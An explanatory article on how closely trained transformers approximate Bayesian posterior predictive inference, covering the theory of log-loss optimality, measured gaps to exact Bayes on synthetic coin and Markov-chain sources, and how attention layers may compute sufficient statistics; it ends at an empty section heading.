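# How closely trained transformers approximate Bayesian posterior predictive inference

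## Exact Bayesian prediction and why training aims at it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on many sequences, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. Most of the large language models behind chatbots are transformers trained this way on text.

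Each training sequence can have its own hidden cause, such as a coin whose bias changes from one sequence to the next. Training on many such sequences can teach a model how often each bias occurs, and so how far a few flips should move a forecast, but not the bias of the next coin. The exact Bayesian solution to this forecasting problem is the posterior predictive distribution (PPD), which is also the unique optimum of the usual training objective. Researchers can check whether a trained network reaches this optimum wherever they can compute the PPD exactly.

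In-context learning is a network's ability to adapt its predictions to the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

### Five ones in 32 flips

Suppose a coin has come up 1 five times and 0 twenty-seven times, and we want the probability that the next flip is a 1. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) gave a small transformer a sequence with these counts in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*

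The raw frequency is 5/32, or 0.156, which looks reasonable here, but predicting with raw frequencies works poorly on short sequences. After a single 0, it assigns zero probability to the next symbol being 1.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible tasks or hidden parameters before any data come in. For the coin the hidden parameter is the bias θ, the probability of a 1. The calculation also needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed flips if the bias were θ. Here that is $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}$. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it sums to one, which gives the posterior, the distribution over biases once the flips have counted. The PPD is the distribution of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. With π for the prior, D for the flips so far and y for the next flip:

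$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'}, \qquad p(y \mid D) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

A uniform prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any flips. The posterior is then Beta(6, 28), a distribution with a single peak, and its mean, 6/34 or about 0.176, is the predicted probability that the next flip is 1. In general, the prediction is (ones + 1)/(flips + 2), as if the coin had already shown one extra 1 and one extra 0.

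The PPD also depends on the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) trained one small transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and another on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds. Under the two-point prior, each 0 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by four and each 1 divides them by four, so 27 zeros and 5 ones leave odds of $4^{22}$ to 1, about 18 trillion to 1. The PPD's probability that the next flip is 1 is therefore 0.2 to more than ten decimal places.

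| Flips so far | Raw frequency | PPD, uniform prior | PPD, only 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undefined | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| one 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| 5 ones in 32 | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.200 |
| 50 ones in 320 | 0.156 | 0.158 | 0.200 |

Both Bayesian columns are exact, so a Bayesian answer is always relative to a prior. The last row shows that more data need not remove this dependence. As data accumulate, the prediction under the uniform prior approaches the observed frequency, but the prediction under the two-point prior never will, because that prior gives a bias of 0.156 zero probability. Counting a network's answer of 0.2 as an error because it differs from 0.176 assumes that the uniform prior is the right one for the network.

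The likelihood in this example depended only on the counts, not on the order of the flips. Data are exchangeable when reordering the observations does not change their joint probability. Aswadi and colleagues recall Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it behaves as if someone first drew a hidden distribution at random from a prior and then drew every observation independently from that distribution. Rows of a table that arrive in arbitrary order are exchangeable, but the words of a sentence are not. The PPD still exists for ordered data such as text, but the likelihood then depends on the order.

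The coin is also an easy case because its integral has a formula. When the hidden parameter is the full set of weights of a neural network, the integral can't be solved by hand. The usual fallback is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the possible parameter values and averages the predictions made at the points it visits. The steps are designed so that, in the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) describes such methods as accurate but sometimes very slow. A long MCMC run is the near-exact reference when the PPD has no formula, though any finite run has some sampling error.

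### Why log loss has the PPD as its optimum

The standard score for a prediction in training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. If the model gives a 1 a probability of 0.176, the loss is 2.50 bits if a 1 comes up and 0.28 bits if a 0 does.

Comparing two forecasts takes one more quantity. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

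$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. (Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at x = 1, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is at most zero.) If coins come from the uniform prior, a forecaster who answers 0.2 after the 32 flips has an average loss 0.0026 bits above the minimum, and one who answers with the raw frequency has an average loss 0.0022 bits above it. These amounts are small, so telling predictors apart by their loss takes careful measurement.

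The main result now needs only a little algebra. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove it in the form used here. Write q(y | D) for the network's prediction. Its expected log loss averages over everything random in the training data, meaning the hidden parameter, the observed sequence and the next symbol:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,D,\,y}\big[-\log q(y \mid D)\big]$$

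Because the hidden parameter θ does not appear inside the brackets, the loss depends only on how often each pair of D and y occurs across the training distribution, with θ averaged out.

We can split the average in two, first over D and then over y given D. With θ averaged out, the distribution of y given D is by definition the PPD, p(y | D). For example, the training sequences that begin with the same 32 flips come from many different coins, in the proportions that the posterior gives, and the share of them that continue with a 1 is the probability the PPD assigns to 1. The network has to produce one output for all of these sequences. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, although no part of the training program computes a posterior.

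What remains is to write −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and take expectations of both parts:

$$L(q) = L(p) + \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid D)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of the exact PPD, which does not depend on the network's weights. The second is an average of KL divergences, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if the network's output matches the PPD on every input with positive probability (or, for continuous data, on all inputs except a set of total probability zero). The PPD is therefore the unique minimizer of the loss.

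The leftover term has two names. The gap to Bayes is the trained network's expected log loss minus that of the exact PPD on the same data. The amortization error is the expected KL divergence from the exact PPD of the training prior to the network's output, averaged over that prior. By the identity above, they are equal when the test data come from the training prior. On other data they can differ, and Feder and Urbanke point out that the gap can then even be negative. Suppose a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases always outputs 0.2. Its amortization error would be large, but on coins that all have bias 0.2, its expected log loss would be lower than that of the exact PPD.

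Amortized inference means training one network to answer all inference problems of a kind, instead of solving each from scratch. It is called "amortized" because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and afterwards a single pass through the network replaces the integral or the MCMC run.

### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation is not specific to transformers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) states the same theorem and notes that the theorem defines the optimal function for any architecture but leaves open whether a particular architecture can represent or learn it. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) write in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that matching the PPD exactly requires infinite training data, a network that can express the PPD, and a training run that finds the optimum.

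The requirement on expressive power can fail even in simple cases. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter note that the transformer they use, which has no positional information, cannot count repeated inputs because its attention layers take weighted averages. In the coin example, 5 ones and 27 zeros have the same average as 10 ones and 54 zeros, but under the uniform prior the PPD is 0.176 for the shorter sequence and 0.167 for the longer one. A network that receives only the average must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong however long it trains.

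The data requirement is the easiest to approach in a laboratory, because a program can generate fresh synthetic sequences at every training step. It is harder to be sure that optimization succeeds. Training adjusts the weights in small steps down a rugged loss surface, and Hülskamp and colleagues observe that for large networks, neither adding parameters nor training longer guarantees a smaller optimization error.

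Even when training brings the average loss very close to the optimum, a network can still make large errors on rare inputs, and these may matter most to anyone relying on its probabilities. The KL term is an average over inputs weighted by how often each occurs, so the training pressure on an input is proportional to its frequency. Under the prior that allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, 32 flips split evenly between ones and zeros about once in 9,000 sequences. The two biases are then equally likely, so the PPD is 0.5. If a network predicts 0.2 there, the KL divergence is 0.32 bits, but the average loss at that position rises by only 0.00004 bits. Under the uniform prior, an even split occurs once in 33 sequences, so the same error raises the average loss about 270 times as much.

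Training does not constrain the network's predictions on inputs with zero probability under the training distribution, because the loss is the same whatever the network outputs there. The formula for the posterior predictive distribution is also undefined for these inputs, since it divides zero by zero. The support of the prior is the set of tasks and context sizes it can generate, so sequences longer than any in training fall outside it. Ortega and colleagues assumed that the network matches the Bayesian solution only for the most probable sequences, and that its behavior on unseen inputs depends on its general ability to extrapolate.

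### Where the idea came from

Ortega and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory state forward. The paper's running example is again a coin. Under the uniform prior, an ideal predictor needs to store only the counts of ones and zeros, so its possible memory states form a grid, and the sequences 01 and 10 lead to the same point on it. The group trained a small recurrent network on ten-flip sequences and found that a two-dimensional plot of its memory states closely resembled this grid.

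*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) systematically compared trained networks with optimal solutions on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks for which those solutions could be computed. After training, the networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. The researchers deliberately chose prediction tasks in which a few running totals summarize everything relevant about the past. The study therefore confirms that training can reach the PPD when the PPD is simple to compute, but it provides little evidence about harder cases.

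Two papers from late 2021 applied the idea to transformers. Müller and colleagues turned it into a practical tool, the prior-fitted network (PFN), which is a transformer trained on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a new dataset, it outputs a posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass. The training loop draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset from the task, hides some of the labels and scores the network's probabilities for the hidden ones. A PFN needs only a program that produces samples, whereas MCMC needs a formula for the posterior, at least up to a constant. PFNs can therefore use priors that are analytically intractable, such as one over neural networks of varying size and shape. In the first tests, on problems with a known solution, the network's curves nearly matched the exact ones.

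*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a Bayesian explanation of in-context learning in language models, where nobody chose the prior. GPT-3, a large language model, could continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although its developers had never trained it to learn from lists of examples. The proposed explanation starts from the coherence of documents. Predicting the next sentence of a biography, for example, requires inferring what sort of document it is. The paper models this with a hidden "concept" that governs each document, and it assumes that the language model fits the distribution of its training text exactly. Given a prompt, the model's output is then a posterior predictive distribution that averages over concepts.

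Prompts have low probability under the training text because they join examples in unnatural ways. A real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for instance. Xie and colleagues prove that Bayesian inference can still identify the right concept if the examples distinguish the concepts strongly enough to outweigh the noise from these joins. Each example then multiplies the posterior weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is below one on average, so this relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

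*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning through Bayesian inference. That seems fair for language models, though the DeepMind report had already made the core argument. The theorem is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns which answer ranks first as the number of examples grows without limit, so it does not show that the probability assigned to that answer is right. It also assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly. When Xie and colleagues trained transformers on their own small synthetic dataset, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss. This could not happen if both fitted the distribution exactly, but it would be expected if prompts are so rare in training that errors on them barely affect the loss.

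A later explainer from the Stanford AI Lab connects the theory to experiments on 12 language models with up to 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely lowered accuracy, whereas replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. On the Bayesian reading, the inputs, the format and the set of possible labels are all evidence about which familiar task the prompt represents, so the model can identify the task without correct labels. The explainer also reports a case that fits this reading less well, in which GPT-3 learned an invented mapping from sports to animals that it is unlikely to have seen in training, and the labels did matter. Both findings concern accuracy and don't compare a model's probabilities with an exact PPD.

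### The network, its target and the world

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish the trained network, the exact PPD under its training prior, and the true process that generates the data in use. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter illustrate the difference with a fair coin and a prior that allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. After 100 flips that split evenly, the odds favour 0.6 by about 790 to 1, because it fits the flips better than 0.3 does, and the exact PPD for a 1 is very nearly 0.6. A network trained on that prior that outputs 0.6 therefore matches the PPD almost exactly, even though 0.5 would be a better forecast for this coin.

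Hülskamp and colleagues use this distinction to divide the error of prior-fitted networks into three parts. Amortization error is the gap between the network's prediction and the exact PPD, and it is the only part that training controls. Context error is the gap between the exact PPD and the prediction of a hypothetical forecaster who knows the hidden task. It arises because the data are limited, so even perfect inference has it. For the uniform coin after 32 flips, it is about 0.02 bits per prediction, several times the error added by the slightly wrong forecast of 0.2 in the example above. Prior error arises when real tasks follow a different distribution from the synthetic ones, as with the fair coin.

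Testing a network on fresh data from its training prior isolates the amortization error, provided the PPD is computable. Tests on real data mix all three errors, so we can't tell from a poor score whether the network approximates its target badly or was trained toward the wrong target. Language models are even harder to test because nobody can write down the prior behind their training text. Experimenters have to choose a prior to compute a Bayesian answer for comparison, and any mismatch may come from that choice as easily as from the network.

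## The measured gap on sequences with a known exact answer

Experimenters who design a data source can often compute the exact PPD at every position of a sequence and measure in bits how far a trained network falls short of it. Feder and Urbanke did this in October 2026 for six sources, ranging from single coins to a mixture of three families of 64-symbol sequences. Their transformers were small, with two to eight layers and 100,000 to 26 million weights. Each training step used 64 newly generated sequences, so the networks could not memorize individual sequences and had to learn what they have in common.

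### Regret and the gap to Bayes

Regret is the expected extra log loss of a predictor compared with one that knows the hidden parameters of the sequence. Write $P_\theta$ for the true distribution of the next token and $Q_M$ for the forecast of predictor M after t tokens. The regret of M, and the gap to Bayes at that position, are

$$r_M(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,x_{1:t}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,Q_M(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(t) = r_{\text{network}}(t) - r_{\text{PPD}}(t)$$

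The exact PPD's regret is the context error described in the previous section. Subtracting it from the network's regret leaves the part that better training could remove. Feder and Urbanke score the network and the PPD on the same test sequences and take the difference within each sequence, which cancels much of the sampling noise.

On coins, the gap is barely measurable. Feder and Urbanke tested the two networks described earlier, one trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other on uniformly distributed biases. When each network predicted coins from its own prior, its gap summed over 256 predictions was under 0.002 bits. When both predicted coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the network with the two-point prior. The corresponding difference between the two exact PPDs is 2.290 bits, and both differences have a standard error of 0.015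 bits.

### Markov chains with shared structure

The other sources are Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. A transition matrix holds the next-token probabilities, with one row for each current token. If the rows were unrelated, a predictor could keep separate counts for each row. Feder and Urbanke mostly chose sources in which the rows are related, so what follows one token is also evidence about what follows another.

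In the paired source, each token stands for a pair of values, and the two values follow independent Markov chains. A table called the encoding assigns a token to each pair, so eight possible values on each side give 64 tokens. Once the encoding is known, a predictor needs to learn only two 8×8 transition matrices, which takes far less data than learning one 64×64 matrix. In the known-encoding version, all sequences use the same table, so a model can learn it during training. In the hidden-encoding version, which has 2×8 pairs and 16 tokens, every sequence has a new random table, and the predictor has to infer from the sequence which tokens share a value.

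In the shared-base source, each sequence has one hidden list of token frequencies, called the base law, and each of the 64 rows is a randomly distorted copy of it. In the control source, the base law is always uniform, so each row gives almost no information about the others. The mixture draws each sequence from the known-encoding, shared-base or control family without revealing which.

Computing the exact answer can take a lot of computation. For the hidden encoding, the PPD is an average over all 259,459,200 distinguishable encodings. For the shared-base source, sequences of 16 tokens or more require a sampling method, for which Feder and Urbanke report a numerical error of at most 0.0023 bits.

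| Source | Layers | Largest gap (bits) | Gap at the last position compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Known encoding | 4 | 0.044 / 0.049 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Hidden encoding | 2 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.105 / 0.096 |
| Hidden encoding | 8 | 0.025 / 0.022 | 0.0024 / 0.0018 |
| Control | 2 | 0.087 | 0.024 to 0.068 |
| Control | 4 | 0.037 / 0.041 | 0.00003 to 0.028 |
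| Shared base | 2 | 0.217 / 0.220 | – |
| Shared base | 8 | 0.007 / 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Mixture, first four tokens | 2 | 0.020 / 0.019 | 0.020 / 0.019 |
| Mixture, first four tokens | 4 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.005 / 0.003 |

A slash separates values from two training runs, and a range covers several settings of the source. The last comparison comes after 1,024 tokens, except for the mixture, where it comes after four.

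When the tokens show the structure openly, a two-layer network comes close to the PPD, and a four-layer network trained on the same number of sequences reduces the largest gap by more than half. The PPD's regret curve also indicates how much data the network needs. Feder and Urbanke set three regret targets for each of four known-encoding settings and recorded when the two-layer network and the PPD first reached them. In six of the twelve cases, both reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, they were one tested length apart, or about 20%.

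The hidden encoding is much harder. After 1,024 tokens, the exact PPD has a regret of 0.0378 bits, while a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 tokens as one ordinary Markov chain has a regret of 0.124 bits. The two-layer networks ended at 0.143 and 0.134 bits, so by this measure they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer networks reached 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits. Without the exact PPD for comparison, the two-layer networks' failure would be easy to miss, because 0.14 bits looks small next to the 4-bit loss of a uniform guess among 16 tokens.

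The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences, but the extra data explains little of the improvement. Two-layer networks trained on the same 25.6 million sequences still had regrets of 0.128 and 0.120 bits. The random seed also matters, at least for intermediate sizes. Two four-layer networks with identical settings but different seeds finished at 0.107 and 0.056 bits.

In several of these comparisons, the gap is widest partway through the sequence. For the two-layer network, it peaks after 32 tokens when the encoding is known and after 256 when it is hidden. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the forecast is a fairly simple function of the data early on, when the posterior is still close to the prior, and late in the sequence, when the posterior has narrowed to almost a single answer. In between, they suggest, the network has to weigh many possibilities that are still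 plausible. The measurements fit this account, but no experiment has tested it directly.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* provides a separate check on other tasks. In one, a random one-to-one mapping links 20 inputs to 20 outputs, and the exact PPD for a new input is uniform over the outputs not yet used. In another, the data come from hidden Markov models, whose underlying state changes but is not observed. The main score is the difference in entropy, which is the average uncertainty of a forecast in bits. Small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact value. Entropy is a weak test on its own, since forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 for a coin have the same entropy, and the paper acknowledges that matching entropy is not sufficient in general. It therefore also reports average KL divergences, which were 0.0012 bits for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.00016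 bits for the hidden Markov models.

The second of these figures is doubtful. The same table gives an average total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two forecasts assign to any event) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence must then be at least 0.0009 bits. The study therefore roughly confirms that small transformers can come very close to the PPD, but Feder and Urbanke's paired measurements are a better guide to how close.

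### Four predictions made in advance

A learning curve that matches the PPD's is limited evidence about what a network has learned. Training minimizes the same average loss that the curve plots, so a network that trains well will approach the PPD's curve however it would behave on unusual data. Feder and Urbanke therefore derived the exact PPD's predictions for four further situations, using only the source family and the prior, and then measured the trained networks without changing their weights. Such predictions can't be adjusted afterwards to fit the results, and they can distinguish the PPD from rival methods that fit the learning curve about equally well.

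**Scrambled labels.** The first test takes networks trained with the known encoding and gives them sequences whose 64 labels have been through a random permutation. The source is as predictable as before, but read with the old encoding, the two halves of each pair are no longer independent. The PPD under the training prior can represent only independent halves, so some regret remains however long the sequence becomes. Write $X_t$ for the token at position t, $A_t$ and $B_t$ for the two values that the old encoding assigns to it, and H for conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about one quantity once another is known. In the long run the regret settles at

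$$R_\infty = \big[H(A_{t+1} \mid A_t) + H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t)\big] - H(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$$

For one group of test sources, this limit averages 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer network had a regret of 2.309 bits and the exact PPD had a regret of 2.299 bits on the same sequences, so the network's gap to Bayes was 0.010 bits. Most of the difference between the network's regret and the limit therefore comes from stopping at a finite length.

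This result is informative because the network's forecasts were about as poor as the PPD's. A uniform guess would have had a regret of 2.89 bits, while the regret of a network that had learned to fill in an ordinary 64×64 table would have kept falling towards zero as the counts grew. Scrambled sequences are also extremely improbable under the training prior, so training put almost no direct pressure on the forecasts for them. The match was worse early in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the PPD's, and that of four-layer networks was about 0.062 bits above. The agreement also doesn't extend to all unfamiliar data, since the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 departs from its PPD by up to 0.17 bits when a coin's bias switches midway.

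After 256 tokens, the experimenters replaced one or both transition matrices of a paired source. The training prior assumes that the matrices stay fixed, so the PPD keeps combining observations from before and after the change. The true distribution and the PPD each split into two independent halves, so the KL divergences of the halves add, and replacing both matrices should raise the expected regret by exactly twice as much as replacing one. Replacing one matrix raised the network's regret after 1,024 tokens by 0.173 bits, which implies an increase of 0.345 bits for two. The measured increase was 0.350 bits.

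This agreement shows that the network kept the two halves apart, but it is weak evidence that the network approximates Bayesian inference. The 0.345 comes from the network's response to a single change, and any predictor that handles the halves separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. Comparing regrets directly is a better test. With both matrices replaced, the network ended at 0.416 bits and the exact PPD at 0.417.

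When a token occurs for the first time, the sequence contains no record of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the other rows still help because they reveal the base law. After 64 tokens in one setting, the exact PPD improves on a uniform guess by 0.799 bits on these predictions, and the eight-layer network improves on it by 0.793 bits. In the control source, the other rows don't help, and the network trained there stayed within about 0.0005 bits of a uniform guess. A simple rule based on overall token frequencies does nearly as well as the PPD in some settings, but where the rows are most strongly distorted, it is 0.211 bits worse than the PPD, while the network is only 0.012 bits worse.

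If a token has appeared before, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps only if the rows differ. To measure the benefit, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on shuffled sequences, which keep the token counts but lose the order. Where all rows were identical, the network trained on ordered data did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled data, which matches the exact calculation. Where the rows differed, using token order improved prediction after 64 tokens by 0.262 bits for the PPD and 0.263 bits for the network, with standard errors just under 0.03.

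Of the four results, those on scrambled labels and changed matrices are stronger evidence than those on first appearances and copying. They test the network outside the training family, where a low training loss guarantees very little. The tests of first appearances and copying stay inside the family, so a small average gap already implies much of the result. At 64 tokens, for instance, first appearances make up about a quarter of the test cases, so a network with an average gap below 0.007 bits is unlikely to be far off on them.

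### Earlier results on functions and binary sequences

Earlier experiments, using coarser measures, found similar agreement. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on lists of inputs x and outputs f(x), with a new function f for each list. They used squared error instead of log loss. The mean of the PPD minimizes expected squared error, so these tests don't show whether the network's uncertainty is right.

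Their clearest case is a mixture of two families of linear functions with ten inputs. The first weight is 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights follow a normal distribution. The exact answer is a weighted average of the answers for the two families, and this average shifts towards the correct family as examples arrive. The network's errors almost exactly matched those of the exact predictor at every prompt length. The researchers also queried the network at 20 new inputs and solved for the weights its answers implied, and the resulting function matched the exact predictor's too. In their interpretation, the network doesn't need separate steps to recognize the task and solve it, because Bayesian averaging does both at once.

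The same study examined whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions. When ten frequencies were equally common in the training functions, the network favoured none of them. When low frequencies were more common, it favoured them after a few examples and dropped the preference once the examples contradicted it. Training weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite bias, which indicates that the preference came from the prior. For some other function families the exact mean had no formula, so the study compared the networks with MCMC or strong standard methods, which makes those comparisons less conclusive.

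Panwar and colleagues also found departures from Bayes. In one experiment, they built functions from 10 of 55 possible quadratic terms and trained networks on a fixed collection of term sets. With up to 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible sets in training, the networks came to handle unseen sets as well as training sets, but lost some accuracy on the training sets. The exact predictor for the training distribution would not do this, because it gives unseen sets zero probability. In *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal describe a related effect they call "forgetting", in which a network trained on a limited set of tasks may first generalize to the full range of tasks and later lose this ability as it fits the training set. Networks with very few layers depart from Bayes in another way, by behaving like gradient descent, which improves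 an answer in small steps. The researchers conjecture that this is the closest such networks can get to Bayes.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used binary sequences in which the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. The context-tree weighting algorithm computes the exact PPD for this source by averaging over all possible dependency patterns up to a maximum length. On sequences of 256 bits, the training length, a six-layer transformer matched the algorithm's total regret, and a large recurrent network came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the recurrent networks did best.

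The larger goal of Grau-Moya and colleagues was to approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction over all computer programs with more prior weight on shorter ones. Networks trained on the output of random programs had a lower loss than a loose upper bound on the ideal loss, but their gap to the ideal is unknown because no computer can calculate Solomonoff induction exactly. The study's evidence of near-optimal prediction comes from the simpler source, for which the exact Bayesian prediction can be computed.

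### What a small average gap leaves open

A network can match the correct forecast without holding the right posterior. Before any flips, a uniform prior over biases and certainty that the coin is fair both give a forecast of 0.5. Matching only the mean of a forecast is even weaker evidence. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two unknown weights and a single observation, where two priors give the same average prediction for a new input. The full forecast has a single peak at that average under one prior and a peak on either side of it under the other, but a test based on squared error cannot tell the two apart.

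To test longer forecasts, Aswadi and colleagues had a network trained on coin flips generate many long continuations, and recorded the fraction of ones in each. With no prompt, the distribution of these fractions closely matched the uniform prior used in training. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, it closely matched the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). The network therefore forecast this simple source as if it had the right prior and updated it correctly.

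A low average can also hide errors on rare inputs, as the evenly split coin flips in the previous section showed. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how large these errors can be. It starts with an exact predictor for binary sequences and an opening that occurs with probability q, then replaces the next N forecasts along one particular continuation with 50–50 guesses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average loss rises by at most qN bits. If q is one in a million, replacing a thousand forecasts adds at most 0.001 bits to the average. But for a source that always produces this opening and continuation, all N forecasts are useless.

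Li and Teng turn this into general bounds. Let η be the gap to Bayes summed over a whole sequence, and w the prior probability of a particular task. Averaged over all tasks in the prior, the approximation adds at most 0.69η to the total squared error of the forecasts. On a single task it can add error of order η/w, and they prove that errors of this order occur in the worst case. The exact PPD's squared error on the task is of order log(1/w). For a one-in-a-million task and an η of one bit, the exact PPD's error is of order 20, while the approximation can add an error of order one million if the sequence is long enough.

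Feder and Urbanke's data rule out some of these possibilities. Their eight-layer networks for the hidden encoding have an average total gap of about 9 bits over 1,024 predictions. A network could produce that average by matching the PPD on 99 sequences in 100 and losing 0.9 bits on every prediction in the remaining one. The total gap would then have a standard deviation of about 90 bits across sequences, but their reported standard error of 0.1 bits over 3,840 test sequences implies a standard deviation of about 6. This check could miss much rarer failures. An opening that occurs once in 100,000 sequences has a 96% chance of being absent from the test set.

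The worst case is also less severe for larger groups of tasks. If a new test distribution gives no task more than C times its training probability, Li and Teng bound the extra squared error by an amount of order log C + Cη. Developers who know which rare tasks matter can use this result by giving those tasks a larger share of the training data. If the tasks make up a fraction λ of the training data, the part of the bound due to approximation is of order η/λ, however rare the tasks were originally.

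## How attention layers compute a Bayesian prediction

A transformer has only two kinds of layer for approximating the PPD. An attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence. It computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position up to and including that one. It compares the query with every key, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. Each attention layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then applies the same small network to each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

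### From counts to a forecast

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that determines the posterior, so a predictor can discard everything else without losing accuracy. For coin flips, the numbers of ones and zeros are enough. Feder and Urbanke write the exact PPD as a summary S of the data followed by a forecast map F:

$$p(y \mid D) = F\big(S(D)\big)$$

The source family determines which statistics of the data are sufficient for prediction, and the prior determines how those statistics map to a forecast. This is why the two coin priors gave different forecasts from the same 32 flips. Feder and Urbanke propose that attention selects and accumulates the statistics and that the feed-forward layers learn the mapping.

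For a Markov chain with unrelated transition-matrix rows, the relevant statistics are transition counts, which record how often each token has followed the current one. In the sequence A B A C A B A, drawn from a three-letter alphabet, B has followed A twice and C once. If every possible row is equally likely beforehand, the PPD adds one to each count, which gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

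An attention head can collect these counts by giving weight to positions that come just after an earlier A. Edelman and colleagues (2024) found such heads in trained networks and called them statistical induction heads. The head outputs an average, two-thirds B and one-third C, which would be the same after six matches as after three. But the exact forecast also depends on the number of observations, as the coin example in the first section showed. A marker at the start of the sequence can supply that number. If the marker always gets as much weight as one match, its share of the attention is 1/4 after three matches and 1/7 after six.

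### Why hidden structure needs more layers

When the rows are unrelated, the forecast after A depends only on which tokens followed earlier A's. In the shared-base source, every row carries information about the common token frequencies, so the summary must also include totals over the whole sequence. The paired source with a known encoding needs only a different selection rule. Feder and Urbanke argue that two heads in one layer are enough in principle.

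If the encoding is hidden, the network first has to determine which tokens share a value. It can do this from their transition counts, because tokens that share a value have similar successors in one respect. One layer has to collect the counts for each token, and later layers have to compare them and group the tokens before the network can pool its observations. This takes several layers because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The exact calculation lists every possible encoding, but a network of this size is too small to do that.

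The measured gaps fit this argument. Doubling the training data cut the eight-layer gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, while extra data had little effect on the two-layer gap. But the eight-layer networks were also four times as wide and had about 48 times as many weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Feder and Urbanke call their account of the mechanism a hypothesis and did not examine attention patterns to test it.

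### Gradient descent across layers

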